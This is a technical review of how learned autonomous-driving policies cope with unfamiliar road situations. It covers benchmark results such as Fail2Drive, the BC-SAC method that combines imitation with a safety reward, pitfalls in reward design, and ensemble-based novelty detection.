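A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. If a policy completes no route without an infraction, its success rate is 0, so its harmonic mean is also 0, however high its driving score.

The developers tested seven learned policies, running each with three random seeds. Five use cameras alone. TransFuser++ adds lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and PlanT 2.0 receives exact object positions. The table gives success rates for these policies and for a rule-based expert.

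| Policy | Success on ordinary routes (%) | Success on changed routes (%) | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7 |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0 |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8 |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8 |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8 |

The success rate of the learned policies fell by an average of 22.8 per cent in relative terms, and their average success rate fell from 63 to 48 per cent. Of the seven policies, PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate on the ordinary routes and the largest relative fall.

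The size of the drop depended heavily on what the car had to do. The next table shows results averaged over the four strongest policies (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0).

| Category | Example of a change | Correct response | Change in harmonic mean (%) | Harmonic mean on changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Construction site in the opposite lane | Drive on as normal | −4.4 | 86 |
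| Visual, longitudinal | Animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | Slow down or stop | −7.2 | 76 |
| Visual, lateral | Unfamiliar object in the lane | Steer around it | −33.6 | 41 |
| Behaviour | Obstacle across the whole road | Stop and wait | −53.6 | 39 |

The policies were fairly good at ignoring irrelevant things and stopping for odd-looking ones, but poor at steering around unfamiliar objects and at manoeuvres that are rare in the training data.

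The 53.6 per cent fall reflects the difficulty of the task as well as its novelty, because for three of the four behaviour classes the paired ordinary route contains no hazard. For those classes, the comparison is between a blocked road and an open one, on which most of these policies score close to 100. The animal crossing is a cleaner comparison, because a pedestrian crosses at the same spot on its paired route. The lateral category has the opposite problem. The policies already did badly at steering around familiar obstacles, so their scores had less room to fall, and they ended at almost the same low score as in the behaviour category.

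### Seeing the hazard and deciding what to do

In one behaviour scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the entire road. The car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5 per cent, the most of any policy, although its input included the obstacle's exact position. TransFuser++ had the smallest fall, 26.7 per cent, but still did not stop reliably. In one run it correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but planned to drive at full speed.

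Better cameras would not have prevented either failure. CARLA's usual obstacles can be passed, so the training data contained examples of steering around obstacles but hardly any of waiting for them to clear. PlanT also did no better than the camera policies when the developers put unfamiliar objects in its lane. It scored 11.7, compared with 11.9 for SimLingo, 11.4 for HiP-AD and 22.8 for TransFuser++.

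The construction sites show which cues the policies had learned instead. An obstacle still blocked the lane in each case, but removing the cones took PlanT from 100 to 0, and removing the main warning sign took TransFuser++ from 33 to 0. SimLingo, which has no lidar, fell only from 76 to 56 without the sign.

PlanT's results show that accurate information about where everything is does not guarantee a sensible decision, but the other policies also had trouble recognising what was on the road. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were better at recognising deer and zebras, whose long legs make them look a little like pedestrians, than pigs and crocodiles. When a group of pedestrians walked along the road ahead, SimLingo often described a car or a cyclist that wasn't there, and it collided in 87 per cent of cases.

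Perception can also become the main limit once another component handles the decisions. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a rule-based checker and a recovery planner to existing policies. These additions raised the success rate of SparseDriveV2, a camera policy, on Fail2Drive from 63.4 to 83.4 per cent, averaged over ordinary and changed routes. Using the simulator's exact scene data instead of the system's own perception raised it to 90.3 per cent.

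Some learned policies stop at a blocked road if the obstacle is familiar. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) parked two cars on either side of a road and moved them together in steps until they closed it. They ran each policy 12 times at the widths they classed as blocked. TransFuser++ stopped every time and HiP-AD 11 times. SimLingo never stopped, and PlanT 2.0 stopped three times with one set of trained weights and never with two others. BridgeDrive, a newer policy, never stopped either and in one case pushed a parked car 55 metres. Yet a policy that never stops at a closed road can evidently still get a good overall score on a benchmark. In the Fail2Drive comparison that Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) compiled in *BLUE*, BridgeDrive has the highest success rate of any learned policy on the changed routes, 75.0 per cent.

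A driver can even get a higher driving score by pushing through than by stopping. At the blocked widths, SimLingo averaged 52.2, while the drivers that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6, because a car that waits indefinitely does not complete the route. Fail2Drive partly avoids this by removing the obstacle after a minute, so a car that waits can finish. Its success rate is still the safer measure, because a run with a collision does not count as a success.

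### The wall with a road printed on it

The hardest Fail2Drive scenario puts a large wall across the road. In four of the five cases, the wall carries a full-size picture of a road. The four strongest policies all fell from about 100 on the open road to 0. SimLingo sometimes planned a path along the printed road, and in one run it correctly identified a vehicle in the picture.

Drivers are unlikely to meet a wall printed with a picture of a road, and a good enough print might fool a person for a moment. A policy that sees a single camera image has little information to distinguish the picture from a real road, and a reward for avoiding crashes cannot supply information that the image lacks. A sequence of images would help, because a flat picture does not change with the car's movement as a real road does.

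However, the fifth wall is plain brick, and a harmonic mean of 0 means that the policies failed there as well. TransFuser++ also failed on all five walls, although its lidar measures distance and is unaffected by what is painted on a surface. The illusion may explain SimLingo's behaviour at the printed walls, but it cannot explain the failures at the brick wall or those of TransFuser++. These look more like the failures at the blocked road, where the policies had never learned to stop for a solid object across both lanes.

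### Why the rule-based expert is not a fair comparison

The rule-based expert's harmonic mean fell by only 1.7 per cent, from 96.3 to 94.6. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended this expert, PDM-Lite, to handle the new scenarios, and it is used in the benchmark to prove that each route can be driven. Developers of the learned policies were not allowed to train on those scenarios, so the comparison does not show that hand-written rules cope with novelty better than learned policies do.

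Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-Drive*, give some idea of how much such adaptation raises scores. Their system surrounds an existing driving model with hand-built skills and controllers, which they revise after studying its failures. They tested it on Fail2Drive before and after making revisions for that benchmark. With SimLingo as the driving model, success averaged over all routes was 67.2 per cent without the system, 80.0 per cent with the unrevised system and 92.0 per cent after the revisions. With AutoMoT, the figures were 64.0, 82.0 and 89.0. The revisions therefore added 12 points with SimLingo and 7 with AutoMoT. More than half of the gain in each case came from the unrevised system, which is a point in favour of hand-built skills.

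The extended expert did much worse when Bulat and colleagues changed the test again. They placed a vending machine so that it stuck out 49 to 68 cm into the lane, leaving at least 2.32 metres for a car 1.84 metres wide. The expert, SimLingo, BridgeDrive and a policy called TFv6 each hit the machine in all 36 runs, while HiP-AD passed without contact in 20. In another scenario, the expert did not register the street barriers as obstacles, so they left the expert out of that test. The expert shifts its path around a list of known obstacles, so it too can fail when it meets something the list doesn't cover.

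A fair comparison would need a rule-based driver written by people who had not seen the scenarios. Policies trained on human driving would also help. Most of the CARLA policies that Ling and colleagues list learned from one of two computer drivers, PDM-Lite or Think2Drive, so Fail2Drive mainly measures what happens when a network imitates a very regular teacher. The drop may not be the same size for policies trained on human logs.

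### Whether anyone has tested a policy trained by reinforcement learning

A useful test of RL as a fallback would be to train a policy with a penalty for crashing and then run it on these scenarios for the first time. The comparison by Ling and colleagues adds five learned policies to the original seven, with success rates on the changed routes from 59.0 to 75.0 per cent. Neither that comparison nor the Fail2Drive results in *ROSE-Drive* and *AutoAgent0* include a policy labelled as trained by RL.

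HiP-AD copied drives produced by Think2Drive, which was trained with RL, but HiP-AD itself never trained with a reward. Orion's training is less clear, because *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) marks it in a table as trained by imitation and RL but counts it in the text among the methods driven by imitation. Orion had the smallest relative fall in success of the seven, 11.5 per cent, but it started from only 52 per cent and was still behind four of the others on the changed routes, so it would be weak evidence however it was trained.

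Zhong and colleagues raised SimLingo's score on the changed routes from 55 to 66 per cent with further training, though they used more imitation rather than a reward. CLEAR would be a more direct test of RL, because Shi and colleagues started from a policy of SimLingo's type and fine-tuned it in closed loop with penalties for collisions. They tested it on Bench2Drive, nuScenes and Longest6 v2, a set of longer CARLA routes, but they report no result on Fail2Drive.

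## Adding a safety reward to imitation

In 2022, Lu and colleagues ran the first large test of whether a reward can make up for missing demonstrations. They trained a policy with imitation and RL together on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. Their method, BC-SAC, combines behaviour cloning (BC) with soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL method that gives the policy a small bonus for varying its choices so that it keeps exploring. Other developers have since combined imitation and RL in much the same way. ReCogDrive, for example, trains on the sum of an imitation loss and an RL loss, according to *DAP* (2025).

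### How the objective combines reward and imitation

BC-SAC looks for the policy that maximises

$$\text{RL return}+\lambda\times\text{log-likelihood of the demonstrations}$$

The RL return is the expected discounted reward, the log-likelihood is the behaviour-cloning objective, and λ sets how much imitation counts.

To see why the reward should take over where demonstrations run out, consider a single state *s*. Let *v*(*s*) be how often the policy visits it in simulated practice and *h*(*s*) how often it occurs in the recordings. Leaving out the exploration bonus, the state contributes roughly

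$$v(s)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]+\lambda\,h(s)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

Suppose again that the policy is 40 cm out of its lane once in 500 moments and the human once in 10,000. Then *v*(*s*) is 20 times *h*(*s*), so the reward counts for 20 times as much, relative to imitation, as it does in a state that both visit equally often. If the human never visits the state, *h*(*s*) is 0 and only the reward counts. Lu and colleagues write on their web page about the method that in such states the agent can "fall back to learning from reward signals".

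If the policy never visits *s* in practice either, *v*(*s*) is also 0, and the state contributes nothing to the objective. If the car reaches that state on a real road, its action depends on how the network generalises from other states. Imitation indirectly influences the policy in every state, because the same network weights produce all its actions.

The developers alternated between the two terms, making eight RL updates for each imitation update. They used a low discount factor of 0.92. If the simulator runs at the recordings' rate of 15 steps a second, a penalty one second ahead counts for 29 per cent of its full value, and one three seconds ahead for about 2 per cent. A collision a few seconds away therefore has little influence compared with the imitation term, so the policy probably has to learn most of its foresight by copying people who look ahead.

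### The two reward formulas

The reward is the sum of two penalties, both measured in metres:

$$R_{\text{collision}}=\min(d_{\text{car}}-1,\;0)$$

$$R_{\text{off-road}}=\text{clip}(-1-d_{\text{edge}},\;-2,\;0)$$

Here *d*<sub>car</sub> is the gap to the nearest other vehicle. A car with a gap of 0.4 m gets 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so it loses 0.6 points at every step. There is no penalty for a gap of a metre or more. The distance to the road edge, *d*<sub>edge</sub>, is negative while the car is on the road and positive once it has left, and "clip" keeps the result between −2 and 0. A car 0.5 m inside the edge gets −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. It gets −1.5 when it is 0.5 m over the edge, and −2 when it is a metre or more over. A car passing between a parked van 0.4 m away and a road edge 0.5 m away therefore loses 1.1 points per step, even if it touches nothing.

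Lu and colleagues started the penalties a metre before a collision or road departure, so that the policy gets a training signal before it fails. They also tried a reward of −1 for either failure and 0 otherwise, but the graded penalties led to fewer failures. Small margins worked better than none, and similar weights for collisions and road departures worked better than unequal ones.

A parked car with a metre of space around it always gets the highest possible reward, which is 0. The formulas omit progress, lanes, red lights and comfort, which the policy is meant to learn from the demonstrations. When the developers added a small reward for progress, the car went considerably farther without becoming much less safe, but a large reward made it drive worse.

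### The San Francisco experiment

Lu and colleagues cut recordings from a fleet of vehicles into 10-second segments, 6.4 million for training and 10,000 for testing. They put all segments from the same vehicle and day in the same set, so that no test segment came from a drive the policy had trained on. The policy received the positions of vehicles, the road layout, the traffic lights and its route as lists of numbers, so the experiment did not test whether it could recognise hazards in camera images. The other road users repeated their recorded movements regardless of what the policy did.

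The developers wanted to test rare scenes but had no good way to measure rarity, so they measured difficulty instead. They trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's own planners would crash or nearly crash if it drove a segment again in simulation. People had labelled 5,600 segments as positive examples and 80,000 as negative ones. The developers then used the classifier to rank 4 million more segments and took the hardest 1, 10 and 50 per cent. The idea came from *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022), in which an imitation planner trained on the hardest 10 per cent of the data had 15 per cent fewer collisions than one trained on all of it.

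The baselines for BC-SAC were plain behaviour cloning, SAC alone with the same reward but no imitation, and MGAIL, a closed-loop form of imitation learning. In MGAIL, a second network learns to distinguish the policy's driving from human driving, and the policy trains in the simulator until the two are hard to tell apart. MGAIL has no penalty for crashing.

Three of the four methods did best on the hard scenes when they trained on the hardest 10 per cent of segments, and the fourth, SAC, did close to its best. The table gives the results for that training set. A failure is a segment with at least one collision or road departure, and progress is the distance covered along the route relative to the human's.

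| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes (%) | Failures, hardest 10% (%) | Failures, hardest 50% (%) | Failures, all scenes (%) | Progress, all scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| SAC alone | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in failures of more than 38 per cent, compares BC-SAC with MGAIL on the hardest 1 per cent of scenes (2.59 against 4.21). The reduction is 55 per cent relative to plain cloning and 40 per cent relative to SAC alone.

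The hardest test set has about 1,200 segments, so BC-SAC failed on roughly 31 and MGAIL on roughly 51. The percentages are averages over three training runs, and MGAIL's result had a standard deviation of 0.95 points between runs. BC-SAC's lead over cloning is big enough to trust. Its lead over MGAIL is probably real, but 38 per cent is only a rough estimate of its size.

The choice of training scenes mattered about as much as the reward. When MGAIL trained on all the data, it failed on 7.28 per cent of the hardest scenes. Training it on only the hardest tenth of the data cut those failures by 42 per cent without the reward.

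The reward helped most when hard scenes were a small part of the training data. BC-SAC's advantage over MGAIL on the hardest scenes was 49 per cent when both were trained on all segments, 38 per cent with the hardest 10 per cent and 15 per cent with the hardest 1 per cent. The 15 per cent difference is well within the noise. Still, one would expect this pattern if a penalty for crashing compensates for the little weight imitation gives to rare moments.

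### Worse results on ordinary driving

On the full mix of scenes, BC-SAC failed slightly more often than MGAIL, in 2.81 per cent of segments against 2.45 per cent. That gap is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it could be chance. BC-SAC also made less progress, covering 87.6 per cent of the human's distance against 96.6 per cent for MGAIL, and that gap is much too large to be chance.

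Oddly, BC-SAC also failed more often on the full mix than on the hardest 1 per cent. The two test sets come from different drives, so their results can't be directly subtracted to find the failure rate on easier roads. But if half of the full mix resembled the "hardest 50 per cent" set and had its failure rate of 1.76 per cent, the easier half would need a failure rate of about 3.9 per cent to produce the overall figure. The same calculation gives 2.7 per cent for MGAIL and 7.5 per cent for SAC alone. Methods that relied more on the reward therefore seem to have driven worse on easy roads.

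A training-time fallback is supposed to leave the policy alone where demonstrations are plentiful, but fine-tuning a policy on a mixture of reward and imitation applies both objectives in every state. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, object that this can spoil behaviour that was already safe, without guaranteeing safety. They would rather leave the policy untouched wherever it can keep the car safe, and change it only in states from which the car can still get back to safety. Training on states where recovery is no longer possible is wasted effort.

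Two later studies also combined cloning with reinforcement learning (RL). *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire et al., 2025) used Waymo's public driving data and measured how often a policy finished a scenario without a collision, road departure or red-light violation. The rate was 79.4 per cent for cloning alone, 96.6 per cent for cloning with the RL algorithm SAC, and 97.4 per cent for SAC alone. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt et al., 2026) trained the same small network in several ways and tested it on nuPlan. Cloning alone scored 53.6 with replayed traffic and 32.4 with reactive traffic, while cloning plus RL scored 77.2 and 78.1.

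The improvement from combining imitation with RL therefore holds up well against cloning, but not against RL alone, at least in V-Max. The reward there also included progress, so demonstrations were less necessary to keep the RL agent moving. However, Charraut and colleagues spent most of their tuning effort on SAC, so neither cloning nor the combination performed as well as it could have.

### What the remaining failures were

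Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of BC-SAC and 40 of MGAIL by cause, all from the hardest 10 per cent of scenes.

| Cause | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped an object with the side of the car | 8 | 16 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Left the road | 2 | 8 |
| Ran a red light and collided | 1 | 2 |
| Strayed into another lane or merged badly, and collided | 7 | 0 |
| Replayed road user hit the car, which was not where the human had been | 15 | 6 |

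The reward appears to have reduced the kinds of failure it penalizes. As a share of failures, clipping fell by half and road departures by three quarters. In one scene, MGAIL hit a pedestrian who got out of a double-parked car, while BC-SAC left enough room. Lu and colleagues suggest that MGAIL does not prevent small contacts because driving that includes them still closely resembles human driving.

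Seven of BC-SAC's failures came from bad lane use, and none of MGAIL's did. BC-SAC's reward accounts for the road edge but not the lane markings, so the policy can move into the next lane to get more space without lowering its reward, as long as no other car is near. Training on the demonstrations discourages this but evidently doesn't always prevent it.

The largest group, 15 of the 40, consists of crashes in which the simulated traffic failed to react. Excluding these and applying the remaining shares to the failure rates on the hardest scenes gives about 1.6 per cent for BC-SAC and 3.6 per cent for MGAIL, which raises the improvement to about 55 per cent. That may be too generous, because a car that slows down for no reason in the middle of an intersection, as SAC alone did in one example, is partly responsible when another vehicle hits it.

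### The argument for calling it a fail-safe

These results show that BC-SAC is better than cloning in difficult San Francisco traffic. To call the reward a fail-safe for OOD situations, one needs four further premises:

1. During training, the policy reaches the OOD states that it will later meet on the road.
2. The simulator behaves realistically in those states.
3. The reward favours the right action in those states.
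4. The network applies what it has learned to similar states that did not come up in training.

If any one of them fails for some hazard, the policy has no particular reason to handle that hazard well.

### Whether practice reaches the right states

Policy-induced shift meets this premise because the policy's own errors take the car to the relevant states in the simulator too. As the policy improves, its errors change, and so do the states it trains on.

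Every BC-SAC run begins from a recorded scene, and the other road users do what they did in the recording, so novel situations have to come from another source. The policy can try many ways of driving past a parked lorry, but it will encounter a lorry shedding its load only if a Waymo car recorded one doing so.

The hardest test scenes were also not out of distribution in any strong sense. The hardest 10 per cent of the training data contains 400,000 segments, and the hardest 1 per cent contains 40,000. About one training segment in ten was as difficult as the scenes in the hardest test. Lu and colleagues openly use difficulty as a stand-in for rarity, and the two are probably correlated. But a difficult scene can be common, such as a left turn across heavy traffic, and a rare one can be easy, such as a horse standing quietly on the verge.

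*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) starts from this gap. Dangerous events such as aggressive cut-ins are so rare in ordinary logs that RL on replayed scenes seldom meets them. The proposed method, ADV-0, has a second network generate several possible paths for another road user and estimates the return *J* that the driving policy would earn against each. It then picks path *k* with probability

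$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-J_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-J_j/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how strongly it prefers the worst case. Suppose the neighbouring car can keep its lane (return 10), drift towards the policy's car (6) or cut in sharply (2). With τ = 4, the probabilities are 9, 24 and 67 per cent, so the policy gets a lot of practice with cut-ins but still sees normal traffic. As the policy improves, the network that generates the paths also trains, so that it keeps finding new weaknesses.

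This helps with rare behaviour by familiar road users. ADV-0 keeps the generated traffic close to natural traffic, because a policy learns little about real roads from a car that swerves into others at every opportunity. It only generates paths for road users, so it cannot add obstacles such as hay bales across the lane.

### Whether the simulator is right there

Log replay is realistic as long as the car stays near the human's recorded path, but the reward is supposed to matter most when the car has left that path. Unresponsive traffic caused 15 failures in testing, and training used the same kind of traffic. A policy trained among cars that never brake for it may learn to keep up with the human's speed whatever the risk, or to dodge cars that would have stopped in real traffic.

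Lu and colleagues kept segments short to limit the problem and expected the imitation term to hold the car near the log. They acknowledge that their method does not account for how other road users would respond to unusual actions by the car. Canevaro and colleagues are stricter and end a training run if the car crashes, leaves the road or departs too far from the human's speed, because they regard the replayed traffic as meaningful only near the recorded drive. Without the speed rule, the policy's score with reactive traffic fell from 86.5 to 84.1. Ending runs early keeps the policy from learning from unrealistic traffic, but it also means that the policy never practises far from the log.

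Reactive traffic also introduces errors. In *Waymax*, the paper on Waymo's public simulator, Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) trained an RL policy among reactive cars, which followed the Intelligent Driver Model, with a penalty of 1 for a collision or a road departure. It collided in 6.5 per cent of runs with reactive cars and 25.2 per cent of runs with replayed traffic. A policy trained on replayed traffic collided less often in both settings, in 4.9 per cent of runs with reactive cars and 8.7 per cent with replayed traffic. Fu and colleagues think that the first policy relied on other cars always stopping for it, and so had little incentive to learn to avoid collisions itself.

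### Whether the reward is right there

A good reward for driving is hard to write. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 papers on RL for driving. For nine of the papers, they could compare the total reward for a car that stays parked with that for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In seven of the nine, the car that crashed received the higher total.

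They also worked out how much risk each reward accepts. Let *p* be the chance of completing a trip at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

*G* is the total reward for the trip. Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and crashing halfway loses 5. Then *p* is one third, so driving earns more on average than staying parked as long as fewer than two trips in three end in a crash. That threshold is equivalent to one crash every 10 km. Raising it to a million kilometres per crash would take a penalty of about a million points. None of the nine rewards required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even under the strictest of them, driving would score better than staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate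 such a teenager does.

Designers keep the penalty low because a policy crashes constantly early in training, and a large penalty would quickly teach it not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves. They also warn against reward shaping, or rewarding habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of the results people want. They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping. The researchers behind eight of the papers described their design process, and all had used trial and error.

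BC-SAC's reward correctly scores crashing below staying parked, but it fails to score a perfect trip above staying parked. Its one-metre margins are also a form of reward shaping. Lu and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues, and reply that they can avoid most of the problem by using imitation for everything except safety.

On familiar roads, the case for combining imitation with a safety reward is fairly convincing. SAC alone swerved, accelerated abruptly and covered 71 per cent of the human's distance. With imitation added (BC-SAC), the steering and acceleration looked much like the human's, and the car covered 88 per cent. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that some hybrids give a manoeuvre a high reward when the demonstrator performs it and a low one when the policy does. BC-SAC avoids this inconsistency because it keeps imitation in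 a separate term and its reward depends only on distances.

But the reply that imitation fills the gaps in the reward is incompatible with the claim that the reward takes over in out-of-distribution (OOD) states. Imitation can fill those gaps only where there are demonstrations. OOD states have none, so the policy has only the two penalties to guide it there.

The safety reward might be enough for a road full of hay bales if the simulator counted the bales as obstacles. It would then penalise hitting them but not stopping a metre short, so it would favour stopping. As written, however, the collision formula measures the distance to other vehicles, although the test counts a collision with any object.

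The reward handles other cases badly. Suppose a car pulls out too late for the policy to stop, and the only way to avoid a collision is to drive onto an empty grass verge. Hitting the car reduces the gap to 0, which carries a penalty of 1 point per step at any speed. Driving a metre or more onto the grass carries a penalty of 2 points per step. The totals also depend on how long each lasts, but a reward that doesn't clearly favour the grass over a collision is unreliable in an emergency.

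Adding more terms does not automatically fix this. Charraut and colleagues compared three rewards for SAC alone:

| Reward | Scenarios without failure (%) | Progress relative to the human (%) | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for collisions, road departures and red lights | 96.7 | 79 | 57 |
| The same, plus following the route and making progress | 97.3 | 165 | 50 |
| The same again, plus speed, speed limits and comfort | 96.2 | 200 | 35 |

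Progress can exceed 100 per cent because the car may drive farther than the human did in the same time. The reward that included a comfort term produced the least comfortable driving, apparently because the policy could get more reward by going fast. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the right balance depends on the region, the weather and the type of road. A reward formula has to include these factors, which human drivers adjust to without thinking.

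### Whether the network generalises

Charraut and colleagues tested how well driving policies generalise across datasets by training one policy with SAC on Waymo's data and another on nuPlan's, then testing both on each dataset. On Waymo scenarios, the Waymo-trained policy finished 97.3 per cent without failure and the nuPlan-trained policy 76.8 per cent. On nuPlan scenarios, the nuPlan-trained policy finished 95.3 per cent and the Waymo-trained policy 87.7 per cent.

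The nuPlan policy collided in 7.3 per cent of Waymo scenarios, about four times as often as the policy trained on Waymo, while the Waymo policy collided no more often on nuPlan than the policy trained there. After collisions and road departures are subtracted, most of the remaining failures in both transfers must be red-light violations, at roughly 15 per cent of Waymo scenarios and 8 per cent of nuPlan ones. The reward penalised running red lights throughout training, but this did not make either policy stop reliably at red lights in the other dataset. Differences in how the two datasets represent traffic lights may partly explain this.

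Training on both datasets solved most of the problem, with 96.2 per cent on Waymo scenarios and 95.4 per cent on nuPlan. Only developers who already have data from the new place can do this. Both datasets also consist of ordinary city traffic, so they are far more alike than an open lane and a blocked one.

### Drift and novel situations compared

The evidence that RL helps with policy-induced shift is strong. Charraut and colleagues disturbed the car's first ten time steps, so that the policy took over from a position the human had not been in. The share of scenarios finished without failure fell from 84.6 to 35.2 per cent for cloning, but only from 97.4 to 94.5 per cent for SAC. A rule-based planner held up about as well, falling from 93.5 to 91.5 per cent, so RL is not the only way to become robust to drift.

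Canevaro and colleagues tested both kinds of shift on one policy, DriveMLP, which they trained by RL, rewarding it for staying close to the human's recorded position and speed. They compared it with Diffusion Planner, an imitation-trained policy whose training included perturbed demonstrations. When they added strong random noise to the steering and acceleration, DriveMLP scored above 82 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, while Diffusion Planner fell to nearly 40.

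With reactive traffic, DriveMLP scored 74.1 and Diffusion Planner 72.5 in scenes where the car starts a left turn, a category missing from the nuPlan training data. On the larger test set of InterPlan, which adds unusual interactions to nuPlan scenes, DriveMLP scored 58.4, ahead of Diffusion Planner's 52.9 but behind the 61.8 of Flow Planner, another imitation-trained policy. Closed-loop training gave DriveMLP a lead of more than 40 points when the disturbance came from its own controls, but little or no consistent lead when the scene was unfamiliar.

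DriveMLP had no graded safety reward, only a fixed penalty when a run ended early, so a policy like BC-SAC might do better in unfamiliar scenes. Lu and colleagues did not test this. They reported no separate result for any object or event deliberately kept out of training, and all their test drives came from the same city as the demonstrations.

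## Fallbacks that act while the car is driving

Unlike BC-SAC's reward, which is used only during training, a run-time fallback operates while the car is driving. It can detect unfamiliar scenes, choose among several plans, or reject a plan the main policy has already made.

### Disagreement as a sign of novelty

A neural network gives an output for any input, usually without a reliable sign that the input is unlike the demonstrations it learned from. Disagreement among several networks can provide that sign. Each network starts with its own random weights and trains on its own random sample of the demonstrations. The networks end up alike where demonstrations are plentiful, because they all have to fit much the same examples, but they tend to extrapolate differently where there are none.

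Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used such an ensemble in a method called robust imitative planning (RIP). Each model *k* estimates *q<sub>k</sub>*(*y*|*x*), which is how likely an expert in scene *x* would be to drive along path *y*. The novelty signal is the variance of the models' answers:

$$u(y)=\operatorname{Var}_k\left[\log q_k(y\mid x)\right]$$

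RIP also plans with the ensemble. It looks for the path whose worst score is best, with an added term for heading towards the goal *G*:

$$y^*=\arg\max_y\left[\min_k\log q_k(y\mid x)+\log p(G\mid y)\right]$$

In a made-up example, two paths serve the goal equally well. Three models score a sharp left at −1, −9 and −8, and a gentle right at −3, −3 and −4. Planning with the first model alone would choose the sharp left. RIP compares each path's lowest score, −9 and −4, and chooses the gentle right. In familiar scenes the models give similar scores, so RIP's plan is close to the one any single model would produce. RIP's planning therefore needs no alarm or threshold.

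Filos and colleagues tested RIP in CARLA on the CARNOVEL benchmark. Every method learned from a computer driver's trips around one town and then drove in settings that those trips did not include. The table gives the share of trips that reached their destination without an infraction. The single model is the same kind as those in the ensemble.

| Setting | Trips | Single model (%) | RIP, worst-case score (%) | RIP, average score (%) |
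|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at odd angles | 70 | 74 | 87 | 84 |
| Busy town | 110 | 47 | 63 | 65 |
| Hills | 40 | 70 | 88 | 98 |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20 | 42 | 38 |

Averaging the models' scores worked about as well as taking the worst score, but using the best score cut success at roundabouts to 6 per cent. Being cautious when the models disagree evidently helps, but RIP still failed at more than half of the roundabouts. Its scores measure how much a path resembles expert driving, not how safe it is, so if no model was trained on relevant driving, the best-scoring path can still end in a crash. The four settings also vary the roads and traffic rather than the objects in the lane, so they are weak evidence of how RIP would handle hay bales.

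To test the novelty signal, Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes for each method and examined the signal four seconds before impact. RIP's variance was a useful warning, but the likelihood from a single model was not. In an extended version, AdaRIP, a variance above a threshold triggers a request for a human driver to take over, and the models then train on the driver's actions. In the experiments, CARLA's autopilot stood in for the human, and success rose with the number of times it took over. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, but it could switch to a cautious policy.

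The models in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong action. If they have all learned to steer around cones rather than obstacles, they will all choose to drive into a construction site that has no cones.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) proves a guarantee for a similar principle. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, compares the policy in use with a small set of validators, which are other policies that fit the demonstrations equally well. The car stops at the first state where any validator would act differently. In simplified form, the proof uses the symmetry between policies drawn from the same pool. If 99 validators and one extra policy are drawn, the extra policy is the first to differ from the policy in use on at most one drive in 100. The expert's policy belongs to the pool, so with suitably chosen validators the car rarely acts differently from the expert before it stops.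 The number of validators depends on how often such failures can be tolerated, not on the length of the drive.

The method needs recordings of the expert in the new environment, but they don't have to include the expert's actions. Dashcam footage from a new city would be enough, but no footage exists of a hazard that has never happened. The guarantee also covers costs only until the car stops, so it treats a stopped car as safe.

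### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate hazard detector gives mostly false alarms if hazards are rare enough. Take a detector that catches 99 per cent of hazards and wrongly reacts to 0.1 per cent of harmless moments, and let one decision in a million involve a hazard. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

$$P(\text{hazard}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.99\times10^{-6}}{0.99\times10^{-6}+0.001\times(1-10^{-6})}\approx0.001$$

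The car gets about 1,000 false alarms for every true one. At ten decisions a second, it makes a million decisions in 28 hours and gets a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Catching 100 per cent of hazards instead of 99 would hardly change the ratio. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million.

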